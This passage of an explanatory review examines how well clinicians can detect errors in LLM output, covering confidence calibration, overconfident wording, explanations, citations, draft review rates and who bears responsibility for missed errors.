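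A low ECE also doesn't mean that a model's confidence ratings can help anyone find its errors. A model that gave every answer a 90% confidence rating and was right nine times in ten would have an ECE of zero, but its right and wrong answers would have the same rating. The AUC (area under the curve) measures how well the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. *Across Generations, Sizes, and Types, Large Language Models Poorly Report Self-Confidence*, an evaluation of 48 older models on 300 gastroenterology questions, found an AUC of about 0.6 even for the best-calibrated ones.

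A model's high confidence can be a poor guide to whether its answer is right. *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure* reports that GPT-4o rated its confidence as high for 165 of its 166 right answers and 67 of its 71 wrong ones. It was right on 70% of all the questions and 71% of those it answered with high confidence.

Newer models do better on ordinary exam questions, but the improvement is less reliable when the right answer is not among the options. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) gave five models 500 multiple-choice questions, then asked the same questions again with the correct option replaced by "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer".

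| | GPT-5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Intact questions: accuracy | 82.8% | 78.4% |
| Intact questions: average confidence | 80.9% | 90.9% |
| Intact questions: wrong with high confidence | 3.4% | 18.0% |
| Right option removed: chose "insufficient information" | 19.2% | 38.2% |
| Right option removed: average confidence | 69.1% | 86.3% |
| Right option removed: wrong with high confidence | 18.6% | 42.8% |

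GPT-5 picked one of the remaining wrong options four times in five, more often than the older GPT-4o, though with less confidence. The wording of the replacement option probably made the task harder. The questions still had all their details, so a model that had worked out the right answer would have had enough information but would not have found that answer among the options. The experiment is more like a doctor asking whether a patient has condition A, B or C when the patient has D. Both models usually picked one of the wrong answers offered.

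Tahermazandarani and colleagues also added warnings to the intact questions. The strongest advised caution because the information might be insufficient. GPT-5's average confidence fell from 80.9% to 79.8% and GPT-4o's from 90.9% to 89.5%. The researchers count these small drops as a failure to respond to uncertainty. That seems harsh, because nothing was missing from the questions and a well-calibrated model had little reason to become less sure.

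### Firm wording and long answers

Clinicians rarely ask a model to give its confidence as a percentage. They are more likely to infer it from the wording, which can be firmer than the evidence. For *Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses*, Maida, Facciorusso and colleagues (2026) wrote a short vignette for each of 59 recommendations in four European guidelines on colorectal disease and asked GPT-5.2 for the best management under current guidelines. Three experts then judged whether each answer matched the guideline's content and whether its tone matched the strength of the recommendation and the quality of the evidence.

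The content was right in 54 of the 59 answers, but the tone was right in only 44. The tone fitted 38 of 44 strong recommendations and 5 of 15 weak ones. Guideline panels label a recommendation weak when the evidence is thin or the best choice depends on the patient, so wording it as "should" or "must" removes a decision that the panel had left to the doctor. A clinician who looked up the guideline might miss the problem, because they would find the same advice there and could take it as confirmation.

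When the researchers asked the model to consider the strength of each recommendation and the quality of the evidence, and to word its answer accordingly, the tone was appropriate in 56 of 59 answers. The prompt described exactly what the experts were scoring, and the experts knew how strong each recommendation was when they judged the wording. Still, the improvement suggests that the model could match its wording to the strength of a recommendation when asked.

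Readers respond to this kind of wording. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o to 301 people in the United States and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The participants were recruited online and were not clinicians, and the questions ranged from exam subjects to trivia. With the models' ordinary explanations, participants separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.6. The models' internal confidence, the probability they assign to an answer while generating it, gave an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78. The models therefore held some information about likely errors that did not reach readers.

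In a further experiment, the researchers varied the answers' length and expressed confidence. Participants trusted answers less when they began with "I am not sure" than when they began with "I am sure". They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare answer of about nine words. The extra text did not help them judge whether an answer was correct. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare answers, both close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

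Clinicians may not respond to length in the same way on a medical question, since they have their own knowledge to check the text against, but if they do, it could be dangerous. In *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models in Vascular Surgery Cases*, Wijetunga, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 42 invented cases to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A panel of vascular surgeons and trainees judged about one management plan in seven unsafe, and longer plans were more likely to be judged unsafe. After adjustment for the plan's overall score and the type of case, each extra word multiplied the odds by 1.003, which compounds to about 2.5 times the odds over 300 extra words (1.003³⁰⁰).

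A likely reason is that one dangerous item was enough to make a whole plan unsafe, and a longer plan has room for more items. For example, six of the 15 plans for a limb that had suddenly lost its blood supply included actively warming the limb, which the panel considered unsafe. A reader can easily miss one such line in 900 words of mostly sound advice.

Showing people a model's uncertainty does not always make them more careful. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with prepared LLM answers, half of which were wrong. The paper does not describe the participants as clinicians. Participants saw no uncertainty information, one score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or the uncertain words shaded red.

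The shaded words made people agree with the AI more often. The single score and the step-by-step scores didn't change agreement but made people less confident in their own answers. People who saw step-by-step scores also searched the web and opened the links less often, as if the scores made checking unnecessary. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. In these experiments, people seem to have treated uncertainty information as another reason to stay with the AI's answer, which is worrying when the scores come from an overconfident model.

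### Explanations

In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, explanations that showed a model was biased did not help clinicians avoid being misled by it, even though an explanation ought to help more than a confidence score because it gives reasons that a clinician can compare with the patient. Those explanations pointed to features of an image, so the result may not apply to LLMs, which can write out an argument.

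Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested whether the form of the argument matters. They recruited 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience and gave each the same 20 cases from a *New England Journal of Medicine* series. Each case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, and the radiologists typed their diagnoses in free text with no time limit.

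The researchers randomly assigned radiologists to four groups. One group of 24 worked without an LLM. Another 24 saw a standard answer from GPT-4, with one diagnosis and little or no explanation. A group of 30 saw a differential diagnosis, a list of five possible conditions in order of likelihood, each briefly justified. The remaining 23 saw step-by-step reasoning that led to a single diagnosis. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in place.

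| Format of GPT-4's answer | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no LLM (95% confidence interval) | Followed a right diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard answer | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 81.2% to 90.1% | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| Differential | 65% for the top diagnosis, 80% for the whole list | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 75.0% to 87.7% | 63.3% to 80.0% |
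| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 90.8% to 94.0% | 30.4% |

Where the table gives a range for following a diagnosis, one end is for cases where GPT-4's explanation was correct and the other is for cases where it was not. For the differential, "following" means giving the diagnosis listed first.

Only step-by-step reasoning gave clearly better results than working without an LLM. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis more often when it topped a differential than when the LLM gave only a bare answer. This is the most striking finding, because doctors value a differential as a guard against premature closure.

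Spitzer and colleagues suggest that written reasoning lets a radiologist see where an argument goes wrong, but their figures only partly support this. Radiologists who saw a standard answer had almost no reasoning to inspect, yet they followed wrong diagnoses about as rarely as those who saw every step. Faulty explanations also did not put radiologists off correct diagnoses. In the step-by-step group, 94.0% followed a correct diagnosis when the explanation was faulty, compared with 90.8% when the explanation was correct. The radiologists may have judged the diagnosis against the image and paid less attention to the explanation.

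The researchers also suggest that a list of five looks complete, so people stop thinking about what it omits. GPT-4's top diagnosis was wrong in seven of the 20 cases. The right diagnosis was further down the list in three of those and absent in the other four. An illusion of completeness could explain errors in the four cases, but not why someone would pass over a right answer that was on the screen. Anchoring on the top item seems a more likely explanation for that. Length is a poor explanation for the difference between the list and the step-by-step reasoning, because they averaged 209 and 189 words.

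The size of the effect is also uncertain. The wrong diagnoses came from only seven cases in the differential group, five in the standard group and four in the step-by-step group, and they were not all the same cases. The extra errors in the differentials may have been easy to believe. Nobody recorded the radiologists' first answers, so some who "followed" a wrong diagnosis may have reached it without help.

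GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, which would have helped the radiologists in that group regardless of what they thought of the reasoning. The researchers repeated the analysis using only cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format. The radiologists' accuracy was then 95.8% with a differential, 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 89.6% with a standard answer and 77.6% with no LLM, and the advantage of step-by-step reasoning disappeared. The researchers note that this analysis leaves out the cases where the format could matter most, and a statistical model that adjusted for GPT-4's errors still favoured step-by-step reasoning. The experiment gives good reason to distrust the top diagnosis in a ranked list, but weaker support for asking a model to show its reasoning.

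Expertise seems to protect physicians from being misled by persuasive explanations in at least some tasks. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes an experiment in which LLM explanations raised lay people's diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when bad advice came with a convincing rationale. DHInsights, apparently describing the same experiment, adds that it used images of skin conditions and that explanations often made participants more confident whether or not the AI was correct. Physicians looking at a skin condition can compare the explanation with what they see. A clinician asking about a drug interaction in another specialty may have no such evidence to check, and could respond more like the lay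 participants.

### Citations

Citations let readers check an answer against sources outside the model. Many medical tools supply them through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a collection of documents and gives the model relevant passages to use and cite in its answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied how physicians use such citations when the answer is right and when it is wrong.

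The researchers built CORA, a RAG system for skin disease. For the study's multiple-choice questions, CORA searched European clinical guidelines and a dermatology textbook, then checked whether the passages it found were sufficient. If not, it reworded the search and tried again, for up to three rounds in all. Llama-4 Scout, an LLM that a hospital can run on its own computers, then answered from the ten best passages and listed the ones it had used.

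Forty-six physicians working in dermatology in 21 countries each answered 16 questions. Twenty of them had at least ten years' experience after residency. For each question, the physicians first recorded an answer alone. They then saw CORA's answer with the cited passages and rated whether each passage contained enough information to support that answer. They were told to rate this separately from whether CORA seemed to be right. Finally, they kept or changed their original answer.

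Across 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse.

| First answer | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 498 | 23 |
| Wrong | 110 | 105 |

Physicians corrected almost five errors for every right answer they gave up. They accepted good advice in 110 of 171 cases (RAIR, 64.3%) and resisted bad advice in 31 of 48 (RSR, 64.6%).

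Rejecting good advice was the more common mistake. Physicians turned down a right answer from CORA 61 times and gave up their own right answer for a wrong one from CORA 17 times. In the other six of the 23 overturned answers, CORA must have agreed with the physician's right answer. CORA was right in 87.5% of the decisions, so copying it every time would have beaten the physicians' 82.6%. Always choosing the better of the two answers would have scored 94.0%.

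The two overall rates hide a sharp difference between answers that physicians thought the citations supported and answers that they thought had no support.

| Physician's view of the citations | Switched to CORA's right answer (RAIR) | Kept own right answer when CORA was wrong (RSR) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supports CORA's answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

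Physicians accepted far more of both CORA's good advice and its bad advice when they saw support. Without it, they resisted errors very well but also rejected two-thirds of the right answers that could have corrected them.

Supportive citations were evidence that an answer was right, so the physicians had reason to consider them. CORA was correct on 92.9% of questions for which most of the physicians judged at least one citation supportive, and on 65.8% of the others. Among the disagreements in the table, CORA was right in 84% of cases with apparent support (121 of 144) and 67% of cases without it (50 of 75). By deferring to answers with apparent support, the physicians as a group gained 93 right answers and lost 15. In those 15 cases, checking the source should have exposed the error but instead gave the physician a reason to accept it.

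According to Chanda and colleagues, a passage can seem to support a wrong answer because it is about the right disease or drug, even though it lacks the fact that settles the question. Suppose a doctor asks which of two creams to use in pregnancy, and the system recommends one and cites a guideline passage that describes it as first-line treatment. The passage is genuine and relevant, but if it doesn't mention pregnancy, it doesn't answer the question. A reader who checks only whether the source discusses the treatment will accept the citation as support.

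The table does not prove that citations caused physicians to defer, because the researchers did not randomly assign good and bad citations. Each physician judged whether a citation was supportive after seeing CORA's answer. Physicians who had already begun to think CORA was right may have read the passages more generously, despite the instructions, in which case their ratings were partly a result of being persuaded. Physicians who were unsure of their first answer might also have been more likely both to see support and to switch.

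The RSR figures are imprecise because they rest on 23 and 25 decisions. If three more physicians in the group with apparent support had kept their correct answers, its RSR would have been 48% instead of 35%. The 95% confidence intervals (17.2% to 52.6% with support, 79.2% to 100% without) are wide but do not overlap. An association this strong is unlikely to be due to chance, though its true size could be quite different.

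The study also had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations, or that reconsidered the questions without CORA, so the rise in accuracy may not all be due to the system. An earlier experiment, which Chanda and colleagues cite, is better evidence that citations themselves can create trust. People trusted LLM answers more when the answers had citations, even randomly selected ones. Those participants were not experts, and they reported their trust instead of making clinical decisions.

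In some respects, the physicians in this study checked more carefully than clinicians normally would. They had to rate every passage before continuing, and the system highlighted the relevant sentences. The researchers hid the titles of the guidelines and the textbook, so a source's reputation could not influence the physicians. The researchers used only questions for which CORA had classified its evidence as sufficient, fewer than half of the original set. A clinician who sees citations from famous journals and opens none of them has tested the answer less than these physicians did.

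### Answers that commit too early

The features discussed so far affect how persuasive a model's answer is. A model may also give an answer before the patient's findings justify one, and a clinician who already favors that answer is then not encouraged to consider alternatives, as in the heparin case.

The main evidence that models do this comes from *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026), which tested 21 models on 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The cases unfolded in stages, from the patient's history through examination and laboratory results, with questions about the differential diagnosis, the tests to order, the final diagnosis and the treatment. The models, which included GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4, all date from 2025 or earlier. The researchers left optional reasoning settings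 off, so current models with reasoning enabled may well do better.

According to Mass General Brigham's press release, *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, every model reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when it had all the relevant information. Failure rates on the differential diagnosis often exceeded 80%. Rao and colleagues conclude that clinicians keep several possibilities open and refine them, while LLMs "collapse prematurely" onto single answers.

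The 80% failure rate reflects strict scoring. The questions asked the model to select every condition that applied, and an answer failed if it left out one right option or included one wrong one. A model that classified each of ten options correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others, would still fail about 80% of such questions (1 − 0.85¹⁰). The gap was smaller on the study's less strict accuracy scores, where models scored about 21 percentage points lower on differentials than on final diagnoses after adjustment. An answer could also fail for being too long, so the failure rate doesn't measure how often a model settled on one diagnosis too soon.

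Rao and colleagues did not test physicians on the same cases. Brodeur and colleagues did compare an LLM with physicians, using 76 emergency department cases, in a study published in *Science* in April 2026 and described by the medical news service epocrates. At initial triage, when least is known about a patient, the LLM identified the correct diagnosis or something very close to it in 67.1% of cases, compared with 50.0% to 55.3% for physicians. The reviewers who rated the answers did not know which were the model's.

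The two findings are compatible because the studies measured different abilities. Brodeur and colleagues checked whether the model's suggestions included the right diagnosis, whereas Rao and colleagues required it to list every reasonable diagnosis. A model that often identifies the right condition at triage can help a doctor greatly. But for the man with chest pain, a list that correctly named the most likely cause would still have been unsafe if it had left out aortic dissection.

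## How often clinicians catch errors when they check

Some clinicians let an AI's error through because they consider the claim and believe it, while others read past it without asking whether it is true. A doctor may know that a vaccination schedule is out of date and still sign a letter that contains it. Reading past errors matters more as clinicians use LLMs to draft replies to patients, visit notes and summaries, because they then only have to approve a finished text.

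### Drafts with planted errors

Biro and colleagues tested how often clinicians catch AI errors in 2025 with 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore and Washington area. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, each physician reviewed and edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained significant errors. One draft misspelled the name of a medication, and one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. Another missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to a stomach bug.

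In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians missed, on average, two-thirds of the four faulty AI-generated drafts. At least 13 physicians missed the error in each faulty draft, and 35% to 45% of physicians sent it without any edits. Only one physician corrected all four. In a survey afterwards, 90% said the drafts were trustworthy and 75% said they were safe to use.

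By these figures, at least four of the 20 physicians edited each faulty draft but left the error in, so an edit is weak evidence that anyone checked the draft's medical content.

The misspelled medication is the clearest case of failing to notice an error, since no physician would have considered the wrong spelling and decided it was right. The ketoacidosis reply is harder to classify. Only five physicians caught the error, but some of the others may have thought about the child's symptoms and agreed that a stomach bug was likely. All 20 physicians worked from drafts, so the simulation can't show how many would have missed the diagnosis when writing their own reply.

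In practice, clinicians don't accept every AI draft. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the records of 75 healthcare professionals at a large New York health system and found that overall use of the drafts was 19.4%. Low use limits how many faulty drafts can mislead patients, but the figure does not show whether clinicians discarded the faulty drafts in particular or mostly the ones whose tone they disliked.

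### Hallucinations and high stakes

A September 2026 study in *npj Digital Medicine* found a lower detection rate. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) reports that junior clinicians in simulated encounters detected only 15.8% of the hallucinations in medical information from GPT-4o. Thirteen percent of the clinicians found none, and detection did not improve when the clinical stakes were higher.

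Ashoo's account does not give the number of clinicians or define detection. The definition could change the result a good deal, because clinicians who have to explain what is wrong will score lower than those who only have to mark a sentence as doubtful. So the 15.8% is not directly comparable with the one-third of faulty drafts that Biro's physicians caught. Ashoo cautions that the result may not apply to experienced physicians.

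The finding about stakes is the most worrying of the three. Busy clinicians can't check everything equally well, so they might reasonably plan to skim routine text and read carefully when a mistake would be dangerous. If the finding holds more widely, that plan offers less protection than they expect.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Some errors would get through even if clinicians gave every sentence their full attention. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating AI into clinical education*, asked 137 general practice trainees in China to judge ChatGPT-4o's answers to exam questions, along with its explanations. Half of the answers were wrong. The trainees marked each one "correct", "incorrect" or "uncertain". Because they had to judge every answer, they were unlikely to miss an error by failing to check.

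The typical trainee accepted 86% of the right answers and 74% of the wrong ones, and overall accuracy was 55%. The researchers also calculated sensitivity, written d′, which measures how well someone tells two things apart regardless of how readily they say yes:

d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. The trainees' average d′ was 0.39, where zero means that a person cannot tell right answers from wrong ones.

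At that level, more suspicion would not have helped much, because the trainees' main problem was telling wrong answers from right ones. Under the standard model behind d′, trainees wary enough to reject half of the wrong answers would also have rejected about 35% of the right ones. Even with the best balance between trust and suspicion, they would have been only about 58% accurate.

These trainees also would not have filtered out many errors in ordinary use. ChatGPT-4o answered about 80% of the full set of exam questions correctly. Out of 100 answers, the trainees would accept about 69 of the 80 right ones and 15 of the 20 wrong ones. Wrong answers would make up 18% of those they accepted, compared with 20% before checking.

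The trainees did worst on the clinical cases section, where ChatGPT-4o also made the most mistakes. They were more suspicious of the answers there, but they were worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones than on the other sections (their d′ was lower). This fits the finding about stakes in the *npj Digital Medicine* study, since people can become more cautious without getting better at finding errors.

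These results probably understate what the trainees could do at work. They were 26 years old on average, and 35% had never used AI. They also answered in supervised groups so that they could not look anything up. The study measured how well they recognised errors from their own knowledge, but a doctor can catch more errors with a guideline open.

### How much text clinicians check

In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026) surveyed 126 professionals at a large Romanian hospital, including physicians, nurses and public health specialists. Fifty-six of them used generative AI for documentation at least once a week, mostly for referral letters and discharge summaries. On average, these users said they checked 70.3% of the outputs line by line before adding them to the record.

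That figure is self-reported, and people may overstate how carefully they check. But even if it is accurate, it limits how many errors clinicians can catch:

Share of errors caught = share of text checked × share of errors found in checked text

If clinicians check 70% of the text and find a third of the errors in it, as Biro's physicians did on average, they catch about 23% of all errors. The figure would be higher if they chose the riskiest documents to check.

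Among the regular users, 64.3% had encountered at least one error that could have affected a patient's care. The rest may have received no such errors, or may have missed them. Users who trusted the tools more checked a smaller share of the output, with a modest correlation of −0.31. The survey can't show which came first. Trust may reduce checking, but people who check less also notice fewer errors and so have less reason to lose trust.

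### Three levels of checking

Ashoo describes three levels of checking an AI answer. The first is whether the sources exist and contain what the answer attributes to them. The second is whether the model has interpreted them correctly, including their limitations and any conflicting findings. The third is whether the conclusion follows from all the evidence and suits the patient.

In an invented case, an LLM recommends a standard dose of a blood thinner for an 82-year-old woman with an irregular heartbeat and failing kidneys, and cites a large trial. Her doctor might need two minutes to open the trial and confirm that it reported fewer strokes. To check the LLM's interpretation, she has to read the methods, where she might discover that the trial excluded people with kidneys as weak as her patient's. That could take 20 minutes, and she would need to know that such exclusions matter. For the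 third level of checking, she has to weigh the trial against other evidence, the woman's recent falls, and a bleed last month. By then, she has done most of the work she would have needed to do to decide without the LLM.

Ashoo ranks the levels by effort but doesn't report measurements of how long each takes. He describes the first as straightforward and the second as cumbersome, and doubts that anyone has time for the third. The model's own explanation isn't a reliable shortcut, because the model generates that too, and it may not reflect how the model reached the answer.

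Some questions don't need all three levels. A doctor who wants the usual dose of an antibiotic only needs to check a formulary. But clinicians may stop at the first level when the error is at the second or third, as Chanda's physicians sometimes did when a relevant citation made a wrong answer look well supported.

Even routine review of AI drafts takes time. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes Tai-Seale and colleagues' study of 10,679 replies to patients' messages in live primary care. Physicians with access to AI drafts spent more time reading and no less time replying, and their replies were longer.

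### Looking for what is missing

To find omissions in a summary, a clinician has to go through the source and check whether each important item appears in the summary, because a missing fact leaves no words to look up.

Checking an AI-written note for omissions takes more reading than checking it for false statements. The best figures on both kinds of error come from *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), in which 50 doctors examined 450 notes that GPT-4 had written from transcripts of primary care consultations. A reviewer looking for false statements had an average of 29 sentences to verify in each note, while finding omissions meant reading the whole transcript, which averaged 110 sentences.

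A clinician who was in the room can rely on memory instead. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that memory may become less reliable, because people remember information better when they produce it themselves than when they only read it. A doctor who asks for a summary of a chart she has never opened has no memory of it to rely on.

AI systems that check notes have trouble detecting omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, gave several LLM-based checkers pairs of notes that were identical except that one contained an error. When the error was an addition or alteration, the checkers scored the faulty note below the clean one in 79% to 94% of pairs. When it was an omission, they did so in only 50% to 63% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

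There is little evidence that clinicians share the AI checkers' weakness at catching omissions. Fox and colleagues point out that the physicians in Biro's simulation caught omissions about as often as factual errors. Physicians may have an advantage because they know what a competent note or reply should contain. A doctor reading about a vomiting child who is also losing weight and constantly thirsty may think of diabetes even though the draft never mentions it.

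Users notice some omissions in practice. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians who gave 147 sets of comments on AI summaries of patients' charts reported missing information more often than hallucinations. This may be because the summaries contained more omissions, not because omissions are easier to spot. In a 2026 evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Pro, cited in *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?*, Grolleau and colleagues found omissions in 25 of 100 summaries and hallucinations in two.

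### From the draft to the record

Asgari and colleagues found hallucinations in 1.47% of note sentences, and the notes omitted 3.45% of transcript sentences. These rates allow a rough estimate of how many mistakes remain after a clinician has checked a note, but they can't be added or compared directly because the transcripts were almost four times as long as the notes.

For every 1,000 sentences of notes (about 35 notes), there were 14.7 hallucinated sentences and 131.7 omitted ones, so omissions were nine times as common. The researchers classed an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management when left uncorrected. Hallucinations were more likely to be major (44%, compared with 16.7% of omissions), but major omissions still outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one.

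The number of errors that reach the record depends on how many the clinician catches:

Errors reaching the record = errors in the draft × (1 − detection rate)

The table applies this to 1,000 sentences of notes and assumes that clinicians catch the same share of every kind of error.

| Share of errors caught | Hallucinated sentences left | Of these, major | Omitted sentences left | Of these, major |
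|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 6.5 | 131.7 | 22.0 |
| 15.8%, as in the study of junior clinicians | 12.4 | 5.4 | 110.9 | 18.5 |
| One-third, as in Biro's simulation | 9.8 | 4.3 | 87.8 | 14.7 |
| 90% | 1.5 | 0.6 | 13.2 | 2.2 |

If clinicians caught one-third of the major errors, about 19 would remain in 35 notes, or roughly one in every two notes. This probably overstates the number of separate mistakes, because a patient may mention the same fact in several sentences. The results also come from a 2023 version of GPT-4 and combine good prompts with bad ones. One of the better prompts produced one major hallucination and ten major omissions in 25 notes. Asgari and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which notes written by people averaged one error and four omissions each.

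Newer commercial products still make errors, but the measured rate depends heavily on how strictly reviewers define an error. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited three AI scribes, tools that turn a recorded consultation into a note. AI reviewers checked 565 notes under strict instructions, and clinicians then confirmed nearly all of a small sample of the errors found. This review found at least one error in 31.3% of the notes. Some notes of telephone consultations described a physical examination. In a sample of the notes, the share with an error ranged from 28% to 97% depending on the standard the reviewers applied.

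Clinicians' detection rates have the same weakness, because a doctor who leaves a sentence alone may have missed an error or may have decided that the wording was close enough. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* (Heydari and Alavi, 2026) describes a study of medical hallucinations in which the reviewers agreed with each other only moderately. Differences in judgement could therefore explain some of the apparent misses in studies of subtle errors, but they are a poor explanation for why most of the physicians in Biro's study sent a reply that overlooked a possible blood clot.

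### When errors are rare

Clinicians may gradually pay less attention to a system that rarely fails, which AHRQ calls a vigilance decrement. Biro and colleagues suggest that this may have affected the physicians in their study, because 14 of the 18 drafts were sound. Errors as serious as those in the other four would probably be much rarer in daily practice, so clinicians would have even less reason to stay alert.

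Suppose a doctor signs 20 AI-written notes a day, one note in 25 contains a major hallucination, and she catches a third of them. She will catch one about every four working days, after reading 75 notes, and miss two others, usually without learning of them. Because she will have found nothing wrong in 74 of the 75 notes, it would be natural for her to start reading faster.

A more accurate model can still be safer, even if clinicians check its output less carefully. When clinicians catch few errors, improving the model's drafts matters more than keeping clinicians vigilant. If they catch a third of the errors, two-thirds reach the record. If a new model makes a third fewer errors, the same number will reach the record even if clinicians catch none. With a detection rate of 15.8%, the new model would need to make only about 16% fewer errors to offset clinicians catching none.

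But this calculation treats all errors as equally harmful. If a new model mostly eliminates trivial mistakes, the remaining errors could be as dangerous as before and reach a less attentive reader. For example, one of the chart summaries described above called a patient's "moderate" heart valve narrowing "severe", which could lead to the wrong treatment.

### Who is responsible for a missed error

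In April 2024, the Federation of State Medical Boards adopted *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* as a policy for the US boards that license and discipline doctors. The policy makes the physician "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and accountable for any harm. Physicians must review records created with AI for accuracy. They should also be able to give a reason for following an AI's recommendation, because following it without one may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. World Medical Association guidance also leaves "ultimate clinical responsibility" with the physician.

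This rule makes sense because the physician knows the patient, has the authority to reject the advice and often decides whether to use the tool. Medical boards also have no power over software companies, so a board that excused the physician could not hold anyone else to account.

The main objection is that the rule assumes clinicians can find errors, and studies have not shown that they can. Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, call it a "fragile assumption" that clinicians can care for patients and also reliably correct complex AI systems. They argue that the arrangement shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. In *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, published a month before the FSMB adopted its policy, Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) warned against relying on clinicians' watchfulness.

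Responsibility may even encourage doctors to accept bad advice. Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe a specialist who believes a thyroid lump is harmless, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she overrides the tool, she has to justify her decision and may be liable if the lump is cancer. If she accepts its output, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy, but she has less to explain. The FSMB policy may add to this pressure, since it says physicians who depart from an AI's recommendation should document why and be prepared to defend the decision if the patient is harmed.

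The objection is a stronger argument against treating a doctor's signature as a safety measure than against holding her accountable for choices she controls, such as using an LLM for an unsuitable task or signing a note she has not read. But the threat of discipline can't make her recognise an error that looks correct to her, and the study of junior clinicians gives little reason to expect that she would notice more errors if the stakes were higher. Duke Health's *Comment* summarises a proposal that effective oversight would require knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical ability to intervene. A doctor approving drafts between appointments normally has the authority to challenge them but may well lack the time to assess them.

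## How the wording of a question changes the answer

An LLM can give a clinician different advice if she sends the same question twice or changes a few words. When she checks an answer, she is checking only one of those the model could have given, and nothing on the screen shows how likely a different recommendation was.

### Why one question can have several answers

An LLM writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, it uses all the text so far to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. That text includes the prompt, which is everything the user typed plus any hidden instructions from the product's developer. Nothing filters out words that have no clinical meaning, so they can affect the probabilities too. Training makes their effect small, but a small effect can change the answer when the top options are almost equally probable.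 *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) cites work by Salinas and colleagues in which an extra space or a polite phrase changed some models' answers on classification tasks.

Chance also affects the answer. Chat products usually pick each token at random, weighted by probability, so a token with a probability of 70% comes up about seven times in ten. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At a temperature of zero, the model always takes the most likely token, and repeated runs come out nearly the same, even when the choice is close. If "scan" has a probability of 51% and "no scan" 49%, the model will recommend a scan every time until changing one word in the question reverses the order. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang) tested models with simulated patients who insisted on a wrong explanation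 for their symptoms, and found that lowering the temperature did not reliably restore the models' accuracy.

Recent models still vary from run to run. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) put the same clinical questions to GPT-5.4 in three identical rounds. The model scored 75.6, 81.3 and 78.5 on one measure of how well it supported its claims with quotations. Each score covers more than 500 claims, so individual answers probably varied more than the scores did.

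### Separating wording from chance

Suppose a doctor asks whether a patient needs a scan, and the model recommends one in 80% of runs with one wording and 60% with another. A researcher who runs each wording once will get conflicting recommendations 44% of the time and may attribute all of these conflicts to the wording. But two runs of the first wording conflict 32% of the time, and two runs of the second conflict 48% of the time. Chance alone therefore produces conflicts 40% of the time on average, so changing the wording adds only 4 percentage points.

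The same arithmetic works for any two probabilities:

Average agreement when each wording is repeated − agreement between the two wordings = (difference in probability)²

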